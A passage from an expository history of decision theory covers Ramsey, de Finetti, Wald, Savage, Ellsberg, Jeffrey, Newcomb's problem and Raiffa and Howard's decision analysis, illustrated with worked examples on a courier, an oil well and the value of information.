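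The next step uses the banknote to measure value. If the courier is indifferent between a certain 44 minutes, which is cutting it fine, and a gamble on the banknote between 20 and 60, then 44 minutes is halfway between them in value. More generally, suppose the courier is indifferent between "A if odd, D if even" and "B if odd, C if even". Then

½·u(A) + ½·u(D) = ½·u(B) + ½·u(C)

and so

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

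Knowing which differences in value are equal is enough to construct an interval scale. By repeatedly finding halfway points, the experimenter can give any delivery time a utility between 0 and 1, as precisely as the number of questions the courier is willing to answer allows.

With utilities in hand, the experimenter can measure any other belief. Suppose 40 minutes turns out to have a utility of 0.8, and the courier is indifferent between a certain 40 minutes and the crossing route. Then the courier's degree of belief that the crossing is open is 0.8. In general, if someone is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble that gives Y if q is true and Z if it is false, their degree of belief in q is

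(u(X) − u(Z)) / (u(Y) − u(Z))

Ramsey proved that degrees of belief measured in this way obey the laws of probability if the person's preferences satisfy Ramsey's axioms. The Stanford experimenters who put nonsense syllables on a die in 1954 were looking for a neutral proposition of this kind.

Ramsey's outcomes were complete ways the world might turn out, and he joked that offering people such options would take "the power of the Almighty". Philosophers have doubted whether anything is truly neutral, since almost any fact could matter to someone. By 1929, when he wrote *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, and no longer as a psychological quantity. He died in January 1930, and economists largely ignored his work until the 1950s.

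### The Dutch book

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar view around the same time. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit of money if the event happens. He showed that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Gamblers call such a set a Dutch book.

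Suppose only one train is due, either a passenger train or a freight train, and either would close the crossing. The courier prices a ticket that pays £10 if a passenger train closes it at £2, and one that pays £10 if a freight train closes it at £1. But the courier prices a ticket that pays £10 if either closes it at £4. An opponent sells the courier the third ticket and buys the other two. The courier's gains and losses are:

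| | Passenger train | Freight train | Crossing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "either" for £4 | +£6 | +£6 | −£4 |
| Sells "passenger" for £2 | −£8 | +£2 | +£2 |
| Sells "freight" for £1 | +£1 | −£9 | +£1 |
| Total | −£1 | −£1 | −£1 |

The courier has in effect bought for £4 what they sold for £3. De Finetti proved that prices which obey the rules of probability never allow a guaranteed loss like this. If the prices are probabilities, every ticket has an expected gain of zero by those probabilities, and so does any combination of tickets. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination can exist.

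The courier's prices can be consistent even when the beliefs behind them are wrong, as when the courier thinks the crossing is almost always closed but it is almost always open. The argument also relies on de Finetti's rule that people name a single price for buying and selling. A courier who would buy the "either" ticket for £2 and sell it for £5 has no definite probability for the event but could still avoid the opponent's trap. If the stakes are so large that each extra pound adds noticeably less utility than the last, the prices depend on the courier's utility for money as well as on belief.

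### Wald's inspector

Statisticians faced a similar problem in deciding what to do with their data. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that tests of new firing methods used far too many shells, when an experienced officer could often see the answer after the first few hundred. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, devised a test that could stop as soon as the results were clear enough. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces how Wald came to treat all of statistics as choosing actions under uncertainty, where mistakes cause losses.

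Suppose an inspector must decide whether to ship or scrap a batch of fuses. In a good batch 10 per cent are duds, and in a bad batch 60 per cent. Scrapping a good batch costs 5 and shipping a bad one costs 10, while the correct decision costs nothing. The inspector can test one fuse first. There are four possible rules, and Wald judged each by its risk, meaning its expected loss in each state:

| Rule | Risk if batch is good | Risk if batch is bad |
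|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 10 |
| Always scrap | 5 | 0 |
| Ship if the fuse works | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ship if the fuse fails | 4.5 | 6 |

The last rule is worse than the third whether the batch is good or bad, so nobody should use it. None of the other three is worse than another in both cases. An inspector who starts with a probability that the batch is bad can use it to average each rule's two risks, then pick the rule with the lowest average. Shipping if the fuse works is best for any starting probability between about 0.08 and 0.53. Below that range the inspector should always ship, and above it always scrap.

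Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. When the number of states is finite and the statistician may choose among rules at random, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some starting probabilities. With two states, each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk for a good batch on one axis and its risk for a bad batch on the other. Random choices among the rules fill in the area between the points. An admissible rule is on the lower left edge of this area, where a straight line can touch the area without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two states, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs extra conditions or has to include limits of rules that minimise expected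 loss.

So a statistician who avoids wasteful rules will act as if starting from some probabilities. It doesn't follow that the statistician believes those probabilities, or that they are sensible. For example, "always ship" is admissible, and suits an inspector who is certain that every batch is good. Wald himself rejected the view that every unknown has a probability. According to Giocoli, he used starting probabilities as a mathematical tool and, where nothing was known about them, preferred to minimise the largest possible risk. By this principle, the best of the four rules above is again to ship if the fuse works. The theorem also assumes that expected loss is the right measure within each state, so it can't justify expected utility from scratch.

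### Savage's omelette

Leonard Savage had worked with Wald's group at Columbia during the war. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he set out to derive statisticians' usual methods from a theory of rational choice. In Giocoli's account, those methods did not follow from the theory, but the book gave economists their standard definition of a rational agent.

Savage began with three sets of things. A state is a way the world might be, and it settles everything that the agent is uncertain about. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. His example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which might be rotten:

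| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

No probabilities or utilities appear in this table. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts meet seven postulates, there is exactly one set of probabilities for the states, and a utility function for the consequences that is fixed up to its zero and unit, such that the person ranks acts by

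P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.)

Savage's central postulate expresses his sure-thing principle. He imagined a businessman considering whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought that, except perhaps for the requirement to rank all acts, no other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance". His theory had no way to express what someone would do if he knew something, so the postulate instead requires that, if two acts have the same consequence in some states, changing that shared consequence should not change which act the person prefers.

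### From bets to probabilities, and then to utilities

To find out which of two events someone thinks more likely, Savage asks which event they would rather have a prize depend on. Suppose the courier would rather win £10 if a passenger train comes than if a freight train comes. We can infer that the courier thinks a passenger train more likely, as long as the preference does not depend on the size of the prize, which one of Savage's postulates requires.

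The sure-thing principle ensures that these comparisons behave like comparisons of probability. If the courier prefers a bet on a passenger train to a bet on a freight train, they should also prefer a bet on "passenger train or crossing open" to a bet on "freight train or crossing open", because both combined bets pay £10 if the crossing is open. The corresponding rule for probabilities is that adding the same amount to both sides of an inequality leaves it true.

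So far the courier has only a ranking of events. To get numbers, Savage assumed that a person can divide the states into as many small pieces as necessary. Tossing a coin repeatedly does this if the courier regards every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the courier would rather bet that the crossing is open than that one of 819 listed sequences will come up, but would prefer the bet on the sequences if the list had 820. Then the courier's probability that the crossing is open is between 819/1,024 and 820/1,024 (0.7998 and 0.8008). Each further toss halves this range, so only one number fits all the comparisons.

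Once events have probabilities, every act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery. Savage showed that two acts which give the same consequences with the same probabilities must be equally good, even if they depend on different events. The sure-thing principle then implies that preferences over these lotteries satisfy the independence axiom, and the rest of the proof can follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

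The theorem requires far more preferences than a cook needs to make an omelette. With two states and six consequences, there are 6² = 36 acts. The cook must rank all of them, including an impossible act that produces a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and wastes the other five if it is good.

### What £10 is worth when the crossing is closed

Inferring beliefs from bets works only if the prize is worth the same in every state. Savage built this into his postulates, but it is often false. In 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to him about a man whose wife needs an operation and has an even chance of surviving it. The man would rather bet £100 on her survival than on a coin, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method would imply that he thinks she will probably live. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but that he would accept it until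 there was something better.

Describing the consequences more fully, as Broome suggested for the cars, doesn't solve this. If "£100 and a living wife" is a consequence, the man must rank an act that gives him £100 and a living wife in the state where she dies.

The problem can also arise without any visible oddity in the choices. Suppose the courier believes with probability 0.8 that the crossing is open. A closed crossing may cost the courier the job, so each pound is worth two units of utility in that case but only one if the crossing is open. The courier's expected utility from a bet that pays a pounds if the crossing is open and b pounds if it is closed is

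0.8 × 1 × a + 0.2 × 2 × b = 0.8a + 0.4b

This gives the same ranking of bets as ⅔a + ⅓b. An observer who assumes that a pound is always worth the same will conclude that the courier's probability is two thirds. The courier's choices meet the relevant postulates, and no further bets on money could reveal the mistake. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state, and choices alone can't establish that.

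Savage ran into a version of this problem when he considered how detailed a description of the world has to be. Ideally, a person would choose once between complete plans for life, covering every eventuality. He compared this to the proverb "Look before you leap", and admitted that nobody could follow it fully even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead isolate a small world, like the cook's two states, and ignore the rest. But "£10" is really a chance to buy things rather than a final consequence, and its value depends on what the small world leaves out. Savage found that a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still yield different probabilities from a larger world that contained it, as with the courier's two thirds and 0.8. He had no general test for when a small world was safe to use.

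His other proverb was "Cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* takes this to mean that the whole theory is valid only where it is feasible to look before every leap, and argues that other decisions need a different theory. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) makes the less sweeping claim that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares a person's problem with that of a gambler in a game of chance. The analogy is convincing in some cases, and in others a different argument is better. This seems a fair description of how people use the theory, though it gives up Savage's claim that anyone who accepts his postulates must treat every uncertainty as a gamble.

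### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge to Savage came in 1961 from Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, and later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. He imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person first chooses between bets I and II, then between III and IV:

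| | 30 red | Black (unknown number) | Yellow (60 minus black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people to whom Ellsberg put the problem chose I and IV. In each of these bets, they know how many balls will win, 30 in the first case and 60 in the second. But choosing I over II means that

P(red) > P(black)

and choosing IV over III means that

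P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives an inequality that contradicts the first line, so no probabilities fit Ellsberg's choices. Changing how much the person values money makes no difference, since the only prizes are $100 and $0. This differs from Allais's problem, where the probabilities are known and the choices rule out any utility function. Ellsberg's choices also break the sure-thing principle directly, because the two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in each pair pay the same.

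Ellsberg attributed the pattern to ambiguity, by which he meant a lack of confidence in one's information about what is likely, because it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. In another version of the problem, people preferred to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour won. Drawing a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn hardly changed their choices.

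These were imaginary bets, and Ellsberg mostly tried them on colleagues and seminar audiences. Laboratory experiments from 1964 onwards repeatedly found the same pattern. But Ellsberg cared less about how often people made these choices than about whether they kept to them after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Samuelson and Debreu obeyed the axioms. Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and the Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Savage, who had corrected his choice in Allais's problem, was among those who persisted in breaking them.

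### Keep the axioms or keep several probabilities

Raiffa argued that people should correct themselves, and his argument did more than appeal to the axioms. He imagined tossing a fair coin before the draw. Plan A gives the person bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, while plan B gives them bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should prefer plan A, because it gives them the bet they prefer whichever way the coin lands. But whatever colour is drawn, each plan pays $100 on one side of the coin and nothing on the other, so both offer an even chance of $100.

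This argument is ingenious but doesn't settle the matter. Bets II and III are each ambiguous, and the coin combines them so that their ambiguities cancel out. A person who dislikes ambiguity could reasonably prefer the combination to either part. Anyone who denies this is assuming independence, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The other main response is to drop the single probability. The person might consider every composition of the urn possible, so that the probability of black could be anything from 0 to ⅔. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent who has a set of probabilities, works out an act's expected utility under each, and judges the act by the lowest. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, bet I is worth ⅓ whatever the composition. Bet II is worth 0 in its worst case, with no black balls. Bet III is worth ⅓ in its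 worst case, with no yellow balls, and bet IV is always worth ⅔. The agent therefore chooses I and IV. A narrower range of probabilities can lead to the same choices. If the probability of black could be anything from 0.25 to 0.4, the four bets are worth 0.33, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.67.

Ellsberg's own rule was to take a weighted average of an act's expected utility, under the person's best estimate of the probabilities, and its worst-case value. With a best estimate of 30 black balls and equal weights, bets I to IV are worth ⅓, ⅙, ½ and ⅔. Neither rule fits the minority who choose II and III, whom Ellsberg considered just as reasonable.

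Like Buchak's cautious gambler, an agent with several probabilities can have trouble sticking to a plan. Suppose the agent chooses IV over III, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If every composition is still possible, the probability of red is now between ⅓ and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and ⅔. Judged by the worst case, III is now worth ⅓ and IV is worth 0, so the agent wants to switch. If the ball had been yellow, III and IV would have paid the same. The agent prefers IV beforehand but would be content with III whatever the announcement, which is what Savage's businessman was supposed to avoid. The models also don't specify which probabilities belong in the set, so a modeller with enough freedom to choose them can explain many different choices.

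Savage never published a full reply. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) concludes from Savage's letters that he never denied breaking his own axioms, and would have considered revising them if a critic had provided an equally exact alternative. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory is the kind of alternative he asked for, but it was published 18 years after his death. By then subjective expected utility had long been standard in economics. Zappia (2022) attributes this partly to Savage's ties with the Cowles Commission, a research group whose economists wanted theories built from simple axioms.

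### Jeffrey's acts with probabilities

Savage's theory works only if the agent's choice leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged. For example, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing without studying would have a utility of 10, passing after studying 9, failing without studying 1 and failing after studying 0. Not studying is better by 1 whether the student passes or fails, so it seems to be the right choice by the sure-thing principle. But "pass" and "fail" should not be treated as states here, because studying affects the probability of passing.

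Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, removed this restriction in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He replaced Savage's states, consequences and acts with propositions, such as "I study" and "I pass". An act is a proposition that the agent can make true by choosing, and it has a probability like any other. The value, or desirability, of an act A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A)·V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A)·V(A and S₂) + …

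where P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. If the student passes with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.3 otherwise, then studying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7.

This theory also avoids some of Savage's other difficulties. Agents don't need preferences about impossible acts, such as making a good omelette from a rotten egg. Jeffrey's theory values "I pass" as an average over all the ways it might be true, rather than as a final consequence. Describing the problem in more detail therefore never changes the answer, as long as the agent's probabilities and desirabilities are consistent with each other. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for such preferences, but its conclusion is weaker than Savage's, because the same preferences usually fit many pairs of probabilities and desirabilities. These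 pairs may even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Some philosophers also object that people who are still deciding what to do can't sensibly assign probabilities to their own choices.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

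Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and utility equals money. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box is worth more whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

But the million is already in the box or it isn't. If p is the probability that it is there, then one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and both are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, but it does nothing to put it there. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis and other philosophers developed causal decision theory around this thought. An agent should divide the possibilities into ways the world might be that are beyond its control, and weight each one by its plain probability, without conditioning on the act:

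U(A) = P(K₁)·u(A and K₁) + P(K₂)·u(A and K₂) + …

Here each K includes what each act would bring about. The student has a 0.3 chance of passing either way, a 0.6 chance of passing only after studying and a 0.1 chance of failing either way. Studying is again worth 8.1 and not studying 3.7. The causal theory and Jeffrey's, which philosophers now call evidential, agree in most ordinary cases but differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

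Evidential theorists point out that people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million, unlike people who take both. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has decided in advance to enrich people who choose badly, and that anyone who finds $1 million in the opaque box could have had another $1,000 by taking both. They also ask what an evidential agent would do if smoking were harmless but a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, but giving up smoking would not change the gene. Some evidential theorists answer that smokers can already feel the craving the gene produces, so they learn nothing more from choosing to smoke. This answer may work for genes, but it is less convincing for a predictor that can foresee the choice itself.

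The causal theory also has a difficult case, which Gibbard and Harper discuss. Death reliably predicts whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will wait for him there. As the man becomes inclined to go to Aleppo, he grows confident that Death will be there, so under the causal theory he should stay in Damascus. If he then decides to stay, the same reasoning implies that he should leave. Under the evidential theory both cities are equally bad, so he may as well stay in Damascus and avoid the cost of the journey.

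## 1951–1984: Decision analysis and the value of information

Savage showed that an agent with orderly preferences over every possible act chooses as if it had probabilities and utilities. But a manager with a factory to build does not yet know which act to prefer. In the late 1950s a few American academics began to use the theory in reverse, deriving preferences from probabilities and utilities. They asked people for these in simple cases, where answers come more easily, and used the answers to calculate what to do in hard ones.

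Howard Raiffa, who violated the axioms in Ellsberg's test and felt guilty about it, was one of them. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls losing faith in the statistics he taught at Columbia but hiding this from colleagues who thought that subjective probabilities had no place in science. In 1957 he moved to Harvard, where he met Robert Schlaifer, a scholar of classical Greek. The Business School had asked Schlaifer to teach statistics when its only statistician retired. Schlaifer read the standard works and decided on his own that they were wrong for business. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), the two men tried to prove that subjectivists could do everything other statisticians could, and do it better.

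Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, was doing similar work, and he and Raiffa independently chose the name "decision analysis". Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, complain that people often mistake the discipline for drawing decision trees, an error they compare to "confusing surgery with the scalpel". In their experience, most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results. A decision tree is still the easiest way to see how the method works.

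### An oil well

Jack Grayson, whose thesis Raiffa supervised, studied how independent oil prospectors decide whether to drill. Suppose a driller believes there is a 0.3 probability of oil at a site. A well that strikes oil will bring her $200,000 after costs, a dry one will lose her $50,000, and if she doesn't drill she gains and loses nothing. For now, assume that she values every dollar equally. In thousands of dollars, drilling is worth

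0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 50 = 25

so she should drill.

She could also pay for a seismic test first. It is positive at 80 per cent of sites with oil and negative at 90 per cent of dry sites. Raiffa drew such problems for his business students as a tree with four moves. The driller decides whether to test, chance determines the result, she decides whether to drill, and chance determines whether there is oil. Squares mark her decisions and circles mark the uncertain events.

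The analyst solves the tree from the far end, averaging at each circle and keeping only the best branch at each square. This requires the probability of oil after each test result, whereas the geologist knows the probability of each result given oil. Bayes's rule converts one into the other:

| Result | Oil | Dry | Probability of result | Probability of oil given result | Value of drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
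| Positive | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 143.5 |
| Negative | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.09 | −28.3 |

She should drill after a positive result and walk away after a negative one. Before she sees the result, this plan is worth 0.31 × 143.5 = 44.5, compared with 25 for drilling straight away. The test is therefore worth 19.5 to her, and she should buy it at any lower price.

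### Asking for the numbers

The design engineers and marketing specialists whom Raiffa and Schlaifer approached at firms such as DuPont and Ford were willing to put numbers on their hunches, although critics had said that real experts would refuse. But their judgements were too confident. When asked for ranges with an even chance of containing the true figure, the experts gave ranges that contained it only about a third of the time. When people complained about building on such poor data, Savage answered, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Raiffa and his students learned to ask for the same judgement in more than one way and to show the expert any contradiction.

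That reply works only if the decision stays the same across the range of plausible probabilities, which an analyst can check. Drilling without a test is worthwhile when 200p exceeds 50(1 − p), where p is the probability of oil, that is, when p is above 0.2. If a geologist puts p between 0.25 and 0.4, the driller can decide without a more precise estimate, but a range of 0.1 to 0.3 is too wide because it includes values on both sides of 0.2.

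The analyst can assess a person's utilities by asking for certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the person finds just as good as the gamble. The analyst first assigns a utility of 1 to a gain of 200 and a utility of 0 to a loss of 50. If a more cautious driller values an even chance of either at 30, then 30 has a utility of 0.5. She next values an even chance of 30 or −50 at −15, which has a utility of 0.25, and an even chance of 200 or 30 at 100, which has a utility of 0.75. The analyst then checks her answers by asking about an even chance of 100 or −15. She should again say 30. If she says 45, one of her answers needs revising.

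Interpolating between the points on this curve gives a gain of zero a utility of about 0.33. Drilling has a lower expected utility, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so this driller should not drill, even though drilling would make her $25,000 on average. The method relies on people's answers to questions about imaginary gambles, including choices between a gamble and a certain sum, like those that produced Allais's pattern. An analyst who asks about certainty equivalents may therefore get a different curve from one who compares gambles with other gambles, and the theory gives no reason to trust one curve over the other.

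### Several objectives at once

In the summer of 1964 Raiffa went to RAND to criticise the methods in its reports. He often found that the analysts had neglected competing objectives, and that "the hard drove out the soft", meaning that what they could measure crowded out the rest. He and his student Ralph Keeney developed a remedy and set it out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their method gives each objective, or attribute, its own utility scale and then combines the scales.

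The simplest way to combine them is to add, but this is right only if the person's preferences meet a strict condition. Suppose someone cares about how long they live and how much they can spend each year. An analyst offers them two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | 40 years, $60,000 a year | 10 years, $20,000 a year |
| Second toss | 40 years, $20,000 a year | 10 years, $60,000 a year |

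Both tosses give an even chance of each lifetime and of each income. They differ only in which lifetime goes with which income. Additive independence requires the person to be indifferent between the two tosses, and between every other pair built in the same way. Let x₀ and y₀ be the worst levels of the two attributes, with u(x₀, y₀) = 0. Indifference then means that

½·u(x, y) + ½·u(x₀, y₀) = ½·u(x, y₀) + ½·u(x₀, y)

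and so

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

The utility of any combination is the sum of what each attribute contributes by itself. If each attribute's utility runs from 0 to 1, the total is u = k₁·u₁(x) + k₂·u₂(y), where the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to 1. To find k₁, the analyst asks the decision-maker to compare a certain outcome, with the best level of the first attribute and the worst of the second, to a gamble that gives the best of both with probability p and the worst of both otherwise. The weight k₁ is the value of p at which the decision-maker finds the two equally good.

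The weight given to each attribute depends on its range across the options. If every possible site for a hospital costs between $100 million and $101 million, cost should get a small weight, even from a treasurer whose main concern is cost. Asking people whether safety is "more important" than cost, without saying how much of each is at stake, therefore produces meaningless weights.

Many people would not be indifferent between the two tosses. Some want to avoid being both poor and short-lived, and others would rather have the money if they live long enough to enjoy it. Keeney and Raiffa offer a weaker condition for such cases. It requires that preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the fixed level of the other, and vice versa. The utility function then has one extra term:

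u = k₁·u₁(x) + k₂·u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁(x)·u₂(y)

Howard studied decisions that risk death using a model in which lifetime and spending interact. The worth of a future is c × (ℓ/ℓ̄)^η, where c is yearly spending, ℓ is the length of the person's remaining life, ℓ̄ is its expected length and η is a positive number determined by the person's trade-offs. So an extra thousand dollars a year is worth more in a longer life. Howard then asked what payment would persuade a person to swallow a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them. Someone for whom $1,000 is just enough values small risks at a rate of $10 million per life. But in Howard's model there is a probability of death beyond which no payment is enough, so this rate doesn't imply that they would sell their life for $10 million.

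### Influence diagrams

Decision trees grow quickly as events are added. Ten uncertain events with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 endpoints, even without any decisions in the tree. In 1981 Howard and Matheson proposed a more compact picture, the influence diagram, which has one circle for each uncertain quantity and one square for each decision. An arrow into a circle means that the probabilities there may depend on the item at the arrow's start. An arrow into a square means that the person will know the item at its start when deciding.

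For the oil well, one arrow runs from "oil" to "test result" and another from "test result" to "drill?". No arrow runs from "drill?" to "oil", because drilling doesn't put oil in the ground, and none runs from "oil" to "drill?", because the driller has to decide before she knows whether there is oil.

Howard and Matheson wanted people without mathematical training to be able to draw and criticise these diagrams. An executive who knows that sales depend on price, but not how, can draw an arrow from price to sales and leave the probabilities to someone else. People also don't have to assess probabilities in the order that events appear in the decision tree. The joint probabilities of three quantities can be built up in six logically equivalent orders, but some are much easier to judge than others. A geologist can judge how likely a test result is if there is or isn't oil, and the analyst can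 then reverse the arrow, using Bayes's rule to calculate how likely oil is given the test result.

### What a test is worth

The best possible test would tell the driller for certain whether there is oil. She would then drill only if there were, which is worth 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000, or $35,000 more than drilling without knowing. This difference is the value of perfect information, and it is the most she should pay for any survey. Howard called it the value of clairvoyance and compared it to the ideal engine in thermodynamics, an unattainable standard against which real engines are measured.

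A second test detects oil 60 per cent of the time and correctly identifies dry sites 50 per cent of the time. A positive result raises the probability of oil to 0.34 and a negative one lowers it to 0.26. Both are above 0.2, so she should drill whatever the result. The test gives her some information about the site, but it is worth nothing to her because it can't change her decision.

The value of information also depends on what else a person can do. In a story by Howard, Joe is thinking of buying a used car. With probability 0.8 it is a "peach", on which he would make $60, and otherwise a "lemon", on which he would lose $100. Buying is worth $28 on average. A stranger knows which it is and offers to tell him for $25. The answer would save Joe $100 one time in five, by stopping him from buying a lemon, so it is worth only $20 and he should refuse the offer.

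The dealer then offers a guarantee, with which Joe would make $20 on a peach and $40 on a lemon. If Joe knows nothing more, he should still buy the car without the guarantee. But the stranger's answer would now let him make $60 on a peach, by declining the guarantee, or $40 on a lemon, by buying it. The answer is therefore worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 − 28 = $28, which is more than the stranger's price of $25. Next, a mechanic offers to test two of the car's ten main systems for $13. A peach has one defective system and a lemon has six, so Joe should buy the guarantee if the mechanic finds any defect. This plan is worth $32.87 after the mechanic's fee, so the stranger's answer is now worth only $23.13.

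Evidence can also make further evidence more valuable. After Joe pays the mechanic but before he hears the report, the stranger's answer is worth $10.13 to him. If the mechanic finds exactly one defect, the probability that the car is a peach falls to 0.6 and the answer's value rises to $24, because Joe is much less sure what he is buying. If the mechanic finds nothing wrong, there is still about a 4 per cent chance that the car is a lemon. Howard would call buying it without the guarantee a good decision even if it later broke down, because he judges a decision by what the person knew at the time.

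Analysis also costs money. In *The Economics of Decision Making*, a thesis that Howard supervised, Rice (1974) treats each further interview or calculation as another experiment, worth doing only if it is likely enough to change the estimates that matter. AI researchers later applied this idea to a machine's own computations.

### The price for a cautious buyer

For someone who values every dollar equally, the gain in expected utility is also the most they should pay. This is not true of a risk-averse person. Suppose the driller has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and a fortune of $100,000. She now won't drill without information. Free perfect information would raise her expected utility from log 100 = 4.61 to

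0.3·log 300 + 0.7·log 100 = 4.93

The gain of about 0.33 is in units of utility and is not a price. A certain fortune of $139,000 has the same utility of 4.93, so learning the answer for free is as good as a gift of $39,000. But the most she should pay for it is the c that solves

0.3·log(300 − c) + 0.7·log(100 − c) = log 100

which is about $34,200. She has to pay before she knows whether there is oil, and seven times out of ten there won't be, so the money will come out of her original fortune, when each dollar matters more to her. Bernoulli's rule for pricing lottery tickets went wrong at the same point, and the cure is again to subtract the price from every outcome. The gift and the price are equal only for people whose attitude to a gamble doesn't change as they get richer or poorer.

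### Howard's bidders and Shannon's bits

The mathematician Claude Shannon had introduced a different measure of information in 1948, for use in communications. If the possible events have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

−(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + …)

and a message carries as much information as it removes uncertainty. In 1966 Howard objected that this takes no account of consequences. By Shannon's measure, if someone is as likely to lose everything in the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same information.

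The driller's uncertainty about oil is 0.88 bits. If all the sums at stake were ten times larger, it would still be 0.88 bits, but perfect information would be worth 350 instead of 35. The weak test removes an average of 0.006 bits and is worth nothing. A third test always detects oil but also gives a false alarm at 40 per cent of dry sites. It removes 0.30 bits, compared with 0.35 for the first test, but is worth more to the driller, at 21 compared with 19.5. She loses more by missing a well than by drilling a dry hole, and Shannon's measure does not account for this difference.

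Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract, which goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost c could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid ℓ anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely and the two independent. If the company bids b, it wins with probability (2 − b)/2 and on average makes b − ½ when it does. Its expected profit is therefore

(2 − b)/2 × (b − ½)

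which is highest at b = 5/4. Howard then calculated how much better the company could do if a clairvoyant revealed one or both of the unknowns:

| What the company learns | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 1 + c/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just under ℓ if ℓ is above ½, otherwise none | 54/96 | 27/96 |
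| Both | Just under ℓ if ℓ is above c, otherwise none | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. If a company knows the rival bid, it can win every contract it wants without bidding lower than necessary. Knowing its cost only lets it adjust its bid a little. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values (29/96 against 28/96), so an analyst can't value them one at a time and add the results.

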